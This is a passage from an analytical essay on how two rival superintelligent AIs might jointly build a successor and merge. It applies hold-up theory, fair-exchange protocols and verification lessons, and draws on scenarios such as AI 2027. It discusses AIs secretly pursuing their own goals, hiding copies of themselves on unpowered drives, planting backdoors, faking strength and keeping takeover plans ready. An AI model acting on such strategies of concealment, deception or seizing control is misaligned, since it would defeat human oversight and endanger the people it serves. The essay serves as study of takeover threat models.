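Once the press is in place, the owner has much less bargaining power. The press would earn only $1,000 a day after running costs if the owner moved it, and the only other customer nearby would pay $3,500. The publisher can therefore cut its payment to just over $3,500, gaining almost $2,000 a day at the owner's expense, and the owner will accept because every alternative is worse. If there were no other customer, the publisher could cut the payment to about $2,500 before the owner would move the press.

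The owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper can't wait long for another press, so the owner might invent breakdowns and demand more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues suggest this may be why newspapers usually own their presses. Book publishers, who are in less of a hurry and can use presses anywhere in the country, usually don't own theirs.

The economist Oliver Williamson had already called this kind of behavior "small numbers opportunism". A firm may have many possible partners before it invests but only one afterward. Two dominant AIs are worse off because each has only one possible partner from the start.

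The main remedy for hold-up that Klein and colleagues examine is a merger, so that one firm owns both the printing press and the newspaper. The parent AIs also want to merge, but they have to build the successor first, so they face hold-up before the merger can protect them.

### Why A might refuse to start

Suppose the successor would be worth 100 in total to the two parents, compared with staying rivals. To build it, A must first spend 60 on things that have no other use. The parents agree to split the net gain of 40 equally. A will get 80 of the successor's value and B will get 20, so each ends up 20 better off after A's costs.

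After A has spent the 60, B threatens to withdraw unless they renegotiate. Neither would now get anything more if the merger failed, so they split the 100 equally. A gets 50 after spending 60, so it loses 10. A can foresee this, so it refuses to start, and the parents never build a successor that would have made both better off.

B can demand a larger weight in the successor's goals, or better odds in the lottery that sets them, instead of money.

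A could insist on the original terms, since B also loses if the merger fails. But A can't recover the 60 whatever it does next, and accepting 50 is better than getting nothing. Insisting protects A only if B believed from the start that A would rather abandon the project than renegotiate.

Even when hold-up doesn't stop the parents from building a successor, it can make the successor worse. Suppose an extra component costs 6 and adds 10 to the successor's value, so the parents would gain 4 between them. If A had to pay the full 6 but would get only 5 of the 10 after renegotiation, it wouldn't buy the component. Klein and colleagues expect firms facing hold-up to avoid specialized investments too, and to pay for standby facilities they otherwise wouldn't need.

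The 60 might include computing power, which a training run uses up even though A keeps the chips. It might also include custom hardware. A chip designed for the successor may be as hard to reuse as the installed press, especially if A no longer trusts it after B's engineers have handled it.

Weakened defenses are a different kind of loss, because they change what each parent can expect if the merger fails. Suppose A has let B's inspectors into its military bases, so a breakdown would now leave A 20 worse off than before and B 10 better off. A deal gives the parents 100 in total and a breakdown gives them −10, so they gain 110 by reaching a deal. If they split that gain equally, A gets −20 + 55 = 35 and B gets 10 + 55 = 65. A's share of the successor has fallen from 50 to 35, although B hasn't attacked and A hasn't spent anything.

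B might reopen the terms without having planned to. *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision* (Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert, 2016) models two partners who work on a joint project and decide together how large it should be. As the work progresses, the more efficient partner comes to want a smaller project, and the less efficient one a larger project. Similarly, two parents who sincerely agreed on how powerful to make the successor could come to sincerely disagree halfway through building it.

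### Outside options and control of the site

A is less exposed if its investment has another use. Suppose A could use the unfinished hardware for its own project, worth 30. How much this helps depends on whether A can do so while the dispute continues.

- If it can, A has 30 without a deal, and the parents split the other 70 equally. A gets 65 and ends up at 5, so it is willing to start. Any other use worth more than 20 would be enough.
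- If A has to give up on the merger for good before it can reuse the hardware, its threat to do so is empty, because it would be giving up 50 to get 30. The parents still split the 100 equally, and A still ends up at −10. The hardware would have to be worth at least 60 elsewhere to protect A fully, in which case A hasn't really sunk anything.

Ownership matters for a similar reason. In the standard economic model, which Müller and Schmitz (2016) describe, a party that owns an asset gets more if bargaining fails, so it gets a better share of any deal and is more willing to invest. For AIs not subject to any court, ownership means physical control. If A controlled the construction site and could finish a cruder machine worth 40 to itself, it would get 40 + 30 = 70 from the negotiation and end up at 10.

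But then A would have more chances to plant a backdoor at the site, and B would have less reason to invest because it would get only 30 of the successor's value. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) treats ownership as the right to decide everything that a contract leaves open, and points out that one party can gain this right only if the other loses it. Joint control of the site protects the parents against sabotage but leaves each of them more exposed to hold-up.

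### Paying in advance and sharing the work

B could try to reassure A by paying 30 before the work begins. If A then builds the successor and they split the 100 equally, each ends up with 20, as they originally intended. But A keeps the 30 whether or not it builds anything. Building still costs 60 and brings in 50, so A does better to take the payment and build nothing. A larger payment doesn't help, because A would keep that too. It would also make A stronger in any later fight with B.

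B would do better to contribute things that are useful only in the successor, so that A can't run off with them. The parents would then be sharing the work. If they reopen the terms partway through and split whatever is still to be gained equally, A ends up with

20 − (A's spending so far − B's spending so far) / 2.

This counts only spending that has no other use, and assumes the whole project costs 60. If A has spent all 60, it ends up at −10, as before. If each has spent 30, each gets the intended 20. If A spends its 30 before B starts, A ends up with only 5. A and B can limit this risk by taking turns spending 10 at a time. A is then never more than 10 ahead, so it never ends up with less than 15.

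Matching contributions in this way requires the parents to agree on what each contribution is worth. B could claim to have sunk as much as A while contributing ordinary chips that it can take back later. It is also not obvious how to weigh building a factory against letting a rival inspect a missile base.

In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) study partners who take turns contributing to a project and can't recover what they put in. Without enforceable contracts, the partners may fail to complete a project that is worth its cost. The outcome is efficient in a variant called a subscription game, in which partners make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the full cost.

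The parents would like to use pledges, but they have no way to enforce them once the total is reached. They can get part of the benefit by setting aside general-purpose equipment and leaving it unaltered until everything else is ready. If the merger fails, each takes its equipment back. They can't recover computing power once they have used it for a training run.

### Working in small steps

Another remedy is to divide the investment into stages, with B paying its share after each one. If B doesn't pay, A stops, so A never risks more than one stage's costs.

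Paying in stages can fail if both parents know which stage is the last. Suppose A does the work in six stages, B benefits from each as soon as A completes it, and B promises to pay A after each one. After the sixth stage, A has nothing left to withhold, so B has no reason to pay. A foresees this and won't do the sixth stage. That makes the fifth stage the last, so B won't pay for that one either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, so A never starts the work.

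Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, avoid this with a model in which no stage is known to be the last. At each stage, the seller invests a little and the buyer repays the seller. The relationship then either breaks down, with a fixed probability, or continues to another stage. The buyer therefore always has something to lose by not paying.

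The stages also have to shrink, with the seller asking for less each time. The buyer will pay a bill only if it is no larger than what the buyer would lose if the seller stopped, and less remains to be gained as the work nears completion.

Their numerical example has a total investment of k, which is worth 2√k to the buyer. The best investment is 1, which produces a surplus of 1. If the seller had to invest everything at once and hope for payment, it would invest nothing. With a 10% chance of breakdown after each stage, Pitchford and Snyder's formula gives these amounts:

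| Stage | Invested in this stage | Total so far | Surplus if work stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Limit | – | 0.81 | 0.99 |

On average, the two sides get 90% of the best possible surplus without any contract. As the chance of breakdown approaches zero, they get almost all of it.

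Whether the instalments shrink or grow depends on who holds the unfinished work. In Pitchford and Snyder's model, the buyer holds it and the instalments shrink. They contrast this with a model of venture capital in which the investor's earlier contributions become collateral, so the instalments eventually grow.

Merging AIs would find it hard to meet the conditions for this solution. Pitchford and Snyder assume that the buyer can observe each stage for free, but inspections that destroy the chips they check are expensive. If every inspection has a fixed cost, the late stages aren't worth inspecting. In the table, at most 0.08 of the surplus remains after the fifth stage, so nobody would pay 0.1 for another inspection. Both sides can work out in advance which stage will be the last, so cooperation fails at that stage and then, by the same reasoning, at each earlier one.

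Pitchford and Snyder note that a little altruism could prevent the unraveling, for example if the seller were willing to hammer in the last nail for free. In experiments, people often keep cooperating for a while in games with a known end. Rival AIs might not have such goodwill.

The observations also have to be accurate. *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring* (Guéron, 2015) studies two players who can raise their contributions to a project over time but never lower them. If each sees exactly what the other does, they can cooperate by raising their contributions gradually, but even a very small amount of noise in their observations can make this fail. So the parents may need good monitoring to keep each other contributing as well as to catch sabotage.

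But monitoring can also make hold-up worse. Krähmer (2024), in *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, finds that an investor can keep some of the gains if the other side can see neither its investment nor how much it values the deal, and if each further unit of investment costs more than the last. Parents that watch each other build the successor give up much of this protection.

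A successor may also be worthless until it is finished. As in the earlier example, the finished successor is worth 100 and costs 60. A does the work in six stages of 10, B promises to pay 5 after each, and they will split the 100 equally at the end. If both keep to the plan, each gains 20. But after two stages, A needs to spend only 40 more to get its 50, so it will carry on even if B stops paying. B then has no reason to make the second payment or any later one. A ends up with at most 50 + 5 − 60 = −5, so it never starts.

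In this case, the parents should divide the work instead of the cost. If only B can make half of the components, A can't finish without B. B has to spend at most 30 to get its 50, so it has its own reason to finish.

### Before the successor can enforce anything

Hold-up didn't arise in the game with the construction service because the service built machines instantly and for free. A successor can be programmed to respond if one parent doesn't transfer its resources, but only once it is finished. While it is still a set of plans and half-tested chips, it can't respond to B's demands.

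The parents could shorten this period by first merging into the simplest machine that could safely hold their resources, then leaving it to build a better one. The merged agent would spend most of the 60, with no partner to hold it up. If A had to spend only 5 before the merger, renegotiation would leave it with 17.5 instead of −10.

This seems to me... 

the most promising of these remedies, though it has costs of its own. The first machine would have to guard everything both parents owned, which a simple machine might not be able to do. It would also have to give the better successor the right goals, with neither parent left to check its work.

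### Delay by the side that is growing stronger

B can also hold A up by stalling. It might ask for another round of inspections, or find one more ambiguity in the specification, while it builds factories elsewhere. A participant in *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 online discussion of how AIs might merge, said the procedure could fail because a weaker side could prolong the negotiations if that helped it gain power.

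The paperclip and staple example shows how much B could gain. Suppose the parents again use Nash's solution to set the lottery, but construction takes a year, during which B grows stronger:

| Balance of power | A's chance in a war | B's chance in a war | Probability of paperclips | A's chance from merging | B's chance from merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.576 | 0.360 |
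| After a small shift | 0.432 | 0.315 | 0.55 | 0.528 | 0.405 |
| After a shift twice as large | 0.384 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.480 | 0.450 |

If the parents sign at 0.6, B has a reason to reopen the terms at the end of the year. If both foresee the small shift, they can sign at 0.55. A still prefers this to war, and B gains nothing by renegotiating later, because the terms will match the balance of power when the successor is finished.

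With the larger shift, A expects 0.48 from waiting, the same as it expects from attacking at the start. If B were growing any faster, A would do better to attack immediately. B might be willing to promise not to use its future strength, but A has no reason to believe it.

Political scientists have used the same reasoning to explain wars between states. James Fearon argued that rational states fight mainly because of private information or commitment problems. A shift in power is a standard example of a commitment problem. Robert Powell developed the idea that bargaining can break down when power shifts quickly relative to what the two sides save by not fighting.

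The parents could try to freeze their growth during construction, but each would then have to check that the other wasn't building anything in secret. They could also work faster, though their inspections would then be less thorough.

Bargaining can be slow even when nobody is growing stronger. *On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations* (Compte and Jehiel, 1995) models two parties who take turns making concessions over a pie. Either can call an arbitrator, who splits equally whatever they haven't yet conceded, at a fixed cost c to each party. If one party concedes a lot at once, the other can keep the concession and call the arbitrator to divide the rest. In equilibrium, no concession exceeds 4c. If arbitration costs each side 1% of the pie, they need at least 25 concessions to divide all of it without the arbitrator.

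Two dominant AIs would have no arbitrator, but a concession can have the same effect as it would under arbitration if it improves the other side's position should talks fail. Such concessions tend to be small and slow, which gives a growing rival more time.

### Secrets that a rival can't unlearn

Information is the hardest investment to recover. A can take back its chips, and perhaps rebuild its defenses, but it can't make B forget where A's missiles are. Disclosing a secret, like weakening defenses, can also leave A worse off and B better off if the project fails.

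A can keep many of its secrets from B and give them straight to the successor after the merger. The difficult secrets are those that B needs during construction, or that A needs to reveal to get a fair deal. If A has a hidden weapon that would help it win a war, it deserves better terms by the logic of the bargain, but it may lose the weapon's advantage by proving that it exists.

In a 2017 discussion of this case, a supporter of merging proposed that the AIs agree on a procedure for checking A's claim, and that B commit beforehand to giving A a larger share if the claim is true. B could make the commitment credible by building it into a successor while A watched.

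A critic replied that B would have to reveal the successor's source code, and with it B's own secrets. Both sides would end up sharing everything with a neutral arbiter, and each would need proof that the arbiter would control all the relevant resources. So they would need a merged superintelligence before they could start bargaining. The critic expected that one side would often prefer to fight, and added that merely mentioning a hidden advantage could weaken that advantage.

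The critic is right that B's promise is worthless unless something enforces it. But checking A's claim is separate from enforcing the deal, and an arbiter that only checks claims doesn't need to own anything.

*Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure that would let humans trade with partly misaligned AIs, describes such an arbiter, the "negotiation box". Each side creates an AI delegate it trusts. The delegates exchange secrets and negotiate inside a secure environment, and only their conclusion comes out. The box is then destroyed and the delegates' memories are wiped. Two rival AIs could use the same arrangement to agree on a successor's goals.

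According to the proposal, the conclusion can itself reveal secrets. In the paperclip example, suppose B knows every number except A's chance of winning a war, and the delegates use Nash's solution. If the box reports a probability of 0.6, B can calculate that A's chance is 0.48. If it reports 0.65, A's chance must be 0.576. B still doesn't know what A's hidden weapon is, but it knows that A has some advantage worth looking for. If either then backs out, B keeps that knowledge.

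The delegates could reveal less by choosing from a short list of possible deals. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests similar methods for negotiations between humans and AIs, such as multiple-choice offers or offers converted into money, so that an AI's answers disclose little beyond what the deal requires. A shorter list would hide more about the rival AIs but fit their actual strengths less well, and it might leave out the only deals that both would accept.

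The parents would also have to build the box together, on hardware that neither could use to spy on the delegates. This is a smaller version of building the successor, and it should take fewer resources because the box doesn't need to run factories or armies. A leak could still be disastrous, though, because the delegates would carry their owners' most valuable secrets.

Even a perfectly sealed box doesn't guarantee that those secrets are true. A's delegate might describe a fleet of submarines that doesn't exist and support the claim with forged records. B's delegate could look for inconsistencies, but to be sure the submarines exist, B might have to send inspectors to them, and A would then have to reveal where they are.

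## Handing over resources without giving either side an opening

To complete the merger, the parents must give the finished successor control of their factories, weapons and computers, and then shut down. If A hands over its missiles on Monday and B is supposed to follow on Tuesday, B could attack overnight instead. A badly arranged handover is therefore more dangerous to A than hold-up, because A could lose everything rather than part of its share.

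### Why someone always sends the last message

Computer scientists have studied a smaller version of this problem, called fair exchange, since about 1980. Alice and Bob each hold something digital that the other wants, such as a secret or a signature on a contract. They want a protocol that either gives each of them the other's item or gives neither of them anything. In *Fair Exchange*, Torabi Dashti and Mauw also require that an honest party can end the exchange without the other's help, so that it never has to wait forever.

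Even and Yacobi argued in 1980 that no protocol can guarantee this without a trusted third party, and Rabin reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns sending messages about their secrets. Each message informs only the person who receives it, so one of them must be first to learn enough to work out the other's secret. If that is Bob, he can stop replying, and Alice never learns his. Cutting the secrets into smaller pieces doesn't help, because one of them can still work out the other's secret first. The argument holds even if every message arrives on time.

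In 1999, Pagnia and Gärtner found a different obstacle, which affects honest parties too. If messages can take any length of time and even one party might crash, no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange. Alice can't tell whether Bob's reply is late or his computer has crashed, so she may wait forever or abandon an exchange that Bob has already completed.

Not all of the parents' assets fit the assumptions behind these results. Another survey titled *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, describes the 1980 proof as applying to digital items that change hands whole, and its definition of strict fairness assumes that nobody takes an item back afterward. A's secrets fit these assumptions well, since A can't take back a password that B has read. An army doesn't fit them, because A can hand it over one base at a time and might be able to recapture or destroy a base if B cheats. Inspectors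 can also see who is running each base.

In one respect, physical assets are harder to exchange than secrets. Alice still knows her secret after she tells it to Bob, but A loses any missile it gives away.

The problem of the last message also remains, because some delivery has to come last and whoever owes it can withhold it. But both results also assume that Alice and Bob have no third party they both trust, whereas the parents have one in the successor they just built.

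With a trusted mediator, fair exchange is easy. Alice and Bob both send their items to the mediator, who passes them on if both arrive in time and otherwise calls off the exchange. Merging parents want the mediator to keep the items, so it doesn't need to pass them on.

According to Pagnia and colleagues, both sides must know what program a mediator runs, and the mediator must stay available, keeping permanent records and eventually answering every request. Joint construction is supposed to meet the first requirement. Availability is harder to ensure between enemies, because the successor has nothing to defend itself with until the transfers begin. Even with the right program, it can't complete the merger if B bombs it while A's forces are changing over.

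### A successor that stands in for whoever transferred

Dai's fallback tells the successor what to do in each case:

| | B transfers | B keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | Carry out the agreed plan | Act as A would have |
| A keeps its resources | Act as B would have | Nothing to act with |

In the paperclip and staple example, if A transfers its resources and B doesn't, the successor fights in A's place, so A still has a 0.48 chance of success. If B transfers too, A's chance rises to 0.576. A therefore loses nothing by transferring first. B then has a 0.27 chance if it goes to war and 0.36 if it merges, so B transfers too.

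In the game with the construction service, both players might keep their resources because each expects the other to do so. Taking turns even removes this problem, since if B can see that A has already transferred its resources, B doesn't have that reason to keep its own.

All this assumes that the successor would fight as well as A. To do so, it needs A's codes and war plans, but B mustn't be able to read these when it inspects the successor. A could supply them when it hands over its resources. B would then need to check only that the successor will ignore them once B has handed over its own resources.

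The table also treats a transfer as a single event, which could be dangerous for B. Suppose A has transferred everything, and B has transferred 60% of its forces when a technical fault delays the rest. B hasn't completed its transfer, so the successor acts as A would. With all of A's forces and most of B's, it would probably attack B.

The parents could avoid this by having the successor keep their assets separate until everything on both lists has arrived. Until then, it would use each parent's assets only as that parent would have, and it would return them if the deal collapsed. B would gain very little by withholding the last missile, because the successor wouldn't switch to the agreed plan without it. The successor would also have to test what it received, since B might deliver missiles that don't work.

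The successor also needs a deadline for the handover. Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a seller who signs a letter saying that the buyer will own a property and owe the price once the buyer signs too. The exchange is fair, but the buyer can wait years before signing, and meanwhile the seller can't sell to anyone else. Without a deadline, B could likewise keep A waiting while building up its own forces.

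A deadline brings back the 1999 problem, because the successor may not be able to tell a slow partner from a dishonest one. Attacking B over a delivery that is an hour late would start the war the merger was supposed to prevent. The successor could instead return everything and let the parents try again, so that a false alarm only delays the merger. This works best if neither parent shuts down until both transfers are complete.

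### Objections about the order of events

Dai proposed the fallback in 2009 to a participant who had imagined two successors, one for each parent. Each successor would start cooperating only after the other had taken over, so one parent still had to go first. Dai answered that the parents could program a single successor so that neither would lose by transferring its resources. The participant replied that he had been making the same point, since each of his successors would stay essentially the same as its parent until the deal took effect. They seem to have disagreed mainly about which version was easier to reason about.

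The participant had a stronger point about authority. A can't rely on B's transfer until it can see that B can't revoke it. B might give the successor command of its missiles but keep a code that overrides the successor's orders. Pagnia and colleagues' rule for digital exchange is that a mediator may revoke a delivery, but the sender must not be able to. In a merger, the successor should likewise be able to return B's missiles, but B shouldn't be able to take them back.

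Another suggestion in the discussion was to transfer resources visibly and gradually. The reply was that small steps are unnecessary if each transfer is safe, and still put something at risk if it isn't. This reply holds only if transfers are instantaneous. A missile might be out of service for a day while engineers replace its control system, and no fallback can fire it during that time. Converting all its missiles at once would leave A defenseless for a day, while converting a tenth at a time would keep nine tenths ready throughout.

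A can't transfer some assets a tenth at a time. The discussion mentioned privileges and obligations toward outsiders, and some of these, such as an alliance, can't be divided. Dai's fallback doesn't require divisible assets, though A's ally would have to accept the successor in A's place.

For a single powerful weapon, the parents could divide control instead. Torabi Dashti and Mauw give the example of a passenger who tears a €100 note in half and gives the taxi driver one half before the ride and the other on arrival. A could fit the weapon with two locks and give the successor one key at the start and the other at the end. The torn note works because the passenger gains nothing by keeping her half, but a rival might gain a lot by keeping a key if that left the successor without the weapon.

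If neither parent is willing to hand over its resources first, both have to do it at the same moment. They can't be sure of doing this by exchanging messages if any message might get lost. The two generals problem shows why. Two generals will win only if they attack together, but any messenger between them may disappear on the way. Whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived, and a reply confirming it just becomes the new last message.

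The parents, A and B, don't need to shut down at the same time if they transfer everything to the successor first. The successor then controls the machines they run on and can switch the parents off in any order. A parent that runs for an extra hour with no resources isn't much of a threat unless it has a hidden reserve.

### A successor with a half in each territory

If the successor's computers are all in A's territory, A can cut their power. The parents could put half in each territory, but the halves would then communicate over cables that the parents control. B could cut the connection after one half had switched to the agreed plan but before the other had, leaving one half cooperating while the other acted for B alone.

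*Gracefully Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules*, by Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues, studies a similar arrangement for trading digital items. Each party owns a computer that contains a tamper-proof module. The modules trust each other, but their messages pass through the owners' computers, and an owner can block them. Even with such modules, no protocol can guarantee fairness if half of the owners may be dishonest, so when there are only two owners, one dishonest owner is enough to defeat the guarantee.

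A random delay can still make cheating unlikely to succeed. The modules first exchange the items without releasing them to the owners. They then exchange fake messages for a secret, random number of rounds before deciding whether the deal goes ahead. The owners can't tell the fake messages from the real ones. If an owner blocks a message during the fake rounds, the modules call off the exchange and neither owner gets anything. A cheating owner therefore has to guess when the real decision happens, and the chance of guessing right is inversely proportional to the average number of rounds. Dai's encrypted stream of ones and zeros relied on the same idea.

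With the payoffs from the audit example, where successful cheating is worth 20, a one-in-ten chance of guessing right is too low to tempt B. If successful cheating were worth 2,000, the chance would have to be about one in a thousand. Getting it that low should be practical, since the extra rounds consist only of messages. It is harder to build modules that neither parent can open and to ensure that messages arrive within a known time.

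### Replacing the old machines gradually

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the scenario in which Consensus-1 first appeared, describes a handover in stages. By 2029, the United States and China have built huge arsenals with the help of AIs that secretly pursue their own goals. The AIs propose that a shared successor replace them both. They design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and the United States replaces its old chips under international monitoring. The successor serves a compromise between the two AIs, though the public believes it will serve both countries.

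In the scenario, neither side would need to trust the other, because a side that defects when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as everything its adversary has. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect designing such a successor to be easy once people know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. They think the replacement itself is trickier, because each side has to confirm that the other is really carrying it out.

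If each side starts with a strength of 1, the defector in this example has 0.7 and its opponents have 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. More generally, let A have resources R_A, let B have R_B, and let f be the share of A's resources that the successor has taken over. If A defects, it keeps (1 − f) × R_A and faces f × R_A + R_B. A outweighs its opponents only while

f < (R_A − R_B) / (2R_A).

If A is twice as strong as B, this is one quarter.

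| Share of A replaced | A against its opponents, if A and B start equal | A against its opponents, if A starts twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 against 1.0 | 2.0 against 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.9 against 1.1 | 1.8 against 1.2 |
| 25% | 0.75 against 1.25 | 1.5 against 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.7 against 1.3 | 1.4 against 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 against 1.5 | 1.0 against 2.0 |

On this count, A's prospects in a war only get worse as the replacement goes on. If A preferred the merger to a war at the start, it should still prefer it halfway through. It also doesn't matter if B falls behind schedule, because if either side defected, all of the other side's machines, old and new, would fight it. Gradual replacement therefore protects whichever side moves ahead, much as Dai's fallback does.

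The count leaves out the order in which A replaces its resources. A could replace its accounting computers first and its weapons last, so the parents would have to measure f by military value, and they may not agree on that value. Some weapons could do enormous damage even if A kept only a few. The count also leaves out the new machines' dependence on A's power lines in A's territory. If A can disable all those machines before it attacks, it faces only R_B, and its remaining resources exceed B's while f is below (R_A − R_B) / R_A. For a parent that is twice as strong, this raises the limit from one quarter to one half.

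### If the successor doesn't fight back

The protection depends on the successor resisting whoever defects. If it stays neutral, the outcome of a fight depends only on the resources A and B still hold. Suppose A and B start with equal resources, and the successor has taken over 30% of A's but 50% of B's. A can then attack with 70% of its original resources while B has only 50% left to defend itself.

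The parents could try to hand over their resources at the same pace, but a small gap matters more as they near the end. Suppose B is five percentage points ahead. Early on, A's old machines might still hold 70% of its resources and B's 65%. Later the same gap leaves A with 10% and B with 5%, and at the end it leaves A with 5% and B with nothing. The last message in an exchange of secrets creates the same problem, though here the parents are giving up missiles.

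A neutral successor is not even the worst case. Suppose the parents start equal and the successor has taken over 30% of each:

| If A attacks, the successor | A's side | B's side |
|---|---|---|
| Resists A | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Stays neutral | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Secretly serves A | 1.3 | 0.7 |

A backdoor would therefore let A use the safeguard against B. Gradual replacement wouldn't expose the backdoor early, because A gains by waiting. If each side starts with 1 unit of resources, A would control 1.9 units and B 0.1 once the successor has taken over 90% of each side. A trial period in which the successor runs a small share of the machines might reveal accidental faults, but probably not a backdoor.

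An honest successor would still have to work out who defected. Suppose B blows up one of its own bases and blames A. If the successor believes B, A has 0.7 against 1.3, even though it has kept every promise. The parents would want the successor to require strong proof before fighting anyone, but this would also give a real attacker more time.

### A year of switching over

Even a perfectly loyal successor can't resist anyone until it has enough hardware. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores this problem. Like *AI 2027*, also by the AI Futures Project, it is a scenario and not a report of a tested method.

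Three AIs negotiate in this version. Elara-3 serves the United States. China runs Deep-2, and Agent-4 has spread across many countries, but both have goals of their own. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, but they have conventional and biological weapons that could do terrible damage. They agree to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe, which is more than their strength alone would justify. The three AIs then design a new Consensus-1 to enforce both a public arms treaty and their private bargain.

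Consensus-1 has to control most of the world's AI chips, and it needs new chips that can run only Consensus-1. The AIs estimate that making enough of them will take nearly a year. Until then, countries rely on cruder measures that inspectors can easily check. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new AI. Intelligence agencies search for hidden data centers, and the United States uses mass surveillance to stop Agent-4 from adding to its biological weapons.

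These measures cover the period when the successor is too small to protect anyone. If the replacement took twelve months at a steady pace, a parent twice as strong as its rival could outweigh its opponents for the first three months, or for six if it could disable the new machines before attacking. Turning off most of the old machines makes such an attack harder and keeps either side from quickly gaining a lead. Inspectors have to make sure nobody switches the idle data centers back on, since they still work.

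The shutdown is also very expensive. Most everyday services can survive it because only 13% of AI computing was serving customers before the treaty. But companies still have to ration access and withdraw their most expensive models, and the economy falls into disarray. The first new chips arrive in the spring, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

The deal holds in the story, but it could have broken down at any time, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep their takeover plans ready. According to the scenario's notes, its main author, Steven, thought success and failure were both plausible and chose success largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo commented that the sequence of upheaval and treaty felt a bit too fast and too optimistic.

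Steven took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the two scenarios are not independent evidence that rivals would settle on a joint successor. He had first tried one ending without such an AI and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He wasn't sure whether this reflected something about the world or his own lack of imagination.

The merger in the 2026 version is also incomplete, because Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 all keep running after Consensus-1 takes over. Agent-4 and Deep-2 wait for Consensus-1 to give them their share of space. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that they gave it the right goals.

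## Hidden reserves, surviving copies and later changes

After the handover, the successor can count everything A gave it and compare the total with A's list, but A wrote that list and could have left things off it. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from a US national laboratory, people who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describe learning to separate two questions. A country's declaration is correct if everything on it exists as described, and complete if nothing that belongs on it is missing. Inspectors can check correctness by going to the declared places, but to check completeness they have to rule out undeclared items everywhere else.

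An AI could leave many things off its list, such as data centers, money, weapons, or people who have agreed to help it. A stored copy of the AI would probably be the hardest to find. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The drive uses no power until someone plugs it in, so B learns very little about whether A is gone by watching A's known machines shut down.

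The successor could also search A's memories, which A should have handed over too. But A could have had one of its programs hide the drive and then erase every record of it. A could then truthfully say that it knew of no copies.

### When hiding something pays

Suppose A gains g from a reserve that the successor never finds, and loses L if the successor does find it, both compared with handing over everything. If the chance of detection is p, A expects to gain (1 − p) × g − p × L by hiding the reserve. This is positive only if

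p < g / (g + L).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, hiding the reserve pays only if the chance of detection is below 10%.

The successor can't punish A after A has shut down, but the parents could specify that it will give A's goals less weight if it finds a reserve that A hid. If the merger is worth 90 to A and the penalty is A's whole share, L is 90. A parent that gets little from the merger has little to forfeit, so lopsided terms make hiding a reserve more tempting for that parent. The penalty also gives B a reason to plant a fake hidden data center and blame A, so here too the successor would need strong evidence before acting.

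MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* uses the term "covert adversary" for a party that cheats only where detection is unlikely and loses if caught once. In ordinary computer security, the defender is the one who loses after a single failure. A party with a hidden reserve is a covert adversary for as long as the reserve stays hidden. If the successor has a 2% chance of finding the reserve each year, the total chance of detection passes 10% in the sixth year. With the payoffs above, A shouldn't hide a reserve that needs decades to become useful, but it might hide one that can act within a month.

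Hiding a reserve is less attractive when the successor controls most of the world's resources. The successor can search any building without permission, and it runs the power grids, banks and chip factories that a growing reserve would need. It can also enforce the penalty for hiding, because A has no army left to resist with. And if A's reserve holds 1% of the world's resources, A can't expect to gain much by fighting a successor that holds the other 99%.

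Even so, a small reserve could matter if it grew quickly. If the successor's resources doubled every year and the reserve's doubled every six months, a reserve that started with 1% would catch up in just under seven years. It would have to stay hidden the whole time, though, and fast growth is hard to hide. A hidden weapon that can kill billions of people would matter even without growing. If A would gain 90 by threatening to use it and lose only 10 if it were discovered, A does better by hiding it unless the chance of detection is above 90%.

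A might also keep a reserve without planning to attack anyone, in case B has put a backdoor in the successor. B might do the same, and neither could easily show that its reserve was only a precaution. Better audits of the successor before it starts running would give both less reason to hide a reserve.

### Pretending to be stronger

A parent can also lie by claiming assets it doesn't have. In the 2017 online discussion of how AIs might merge, one participant warned that a weaker side could fake the size of its army, and gave the example of North Korea parading wooden missiles.

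Exaggerating strength and hiding weapons both distort the deal, but A gets better terms if it looks strong, so hiding a real weapon gets it worse terms. In the paperclip example, A gained 0.048 from the merger by convincing B that A's chance of winning a war was 0.576 instead of 0.48. If A had a weapon that really raised its chance that much, hiding it would benefit A only if the secret were worth more than 0.048, even if nobody ever found the weapon.

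The handover exposes some bluffs, because A has to deliver what it claimed to have. The parents could make A's weight depend on what arrives. But suppose A declared 100 missiles and delivers 60. B can't tell whether A invented the other 40 or kept them, and if A invented them, it can't prove they never existed. If A expects to be punished for missing missiles, it would do better not to invent any.

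Iraq's experience shows how hard it can be to convince a rival that nothing is left. As Kelley recounts in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Iraq obstructed inspectors after its defeat in 1991 but cooperated extensively in 2003. The IAEA thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had a nuclear program, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

### How inspectors checked South Africa

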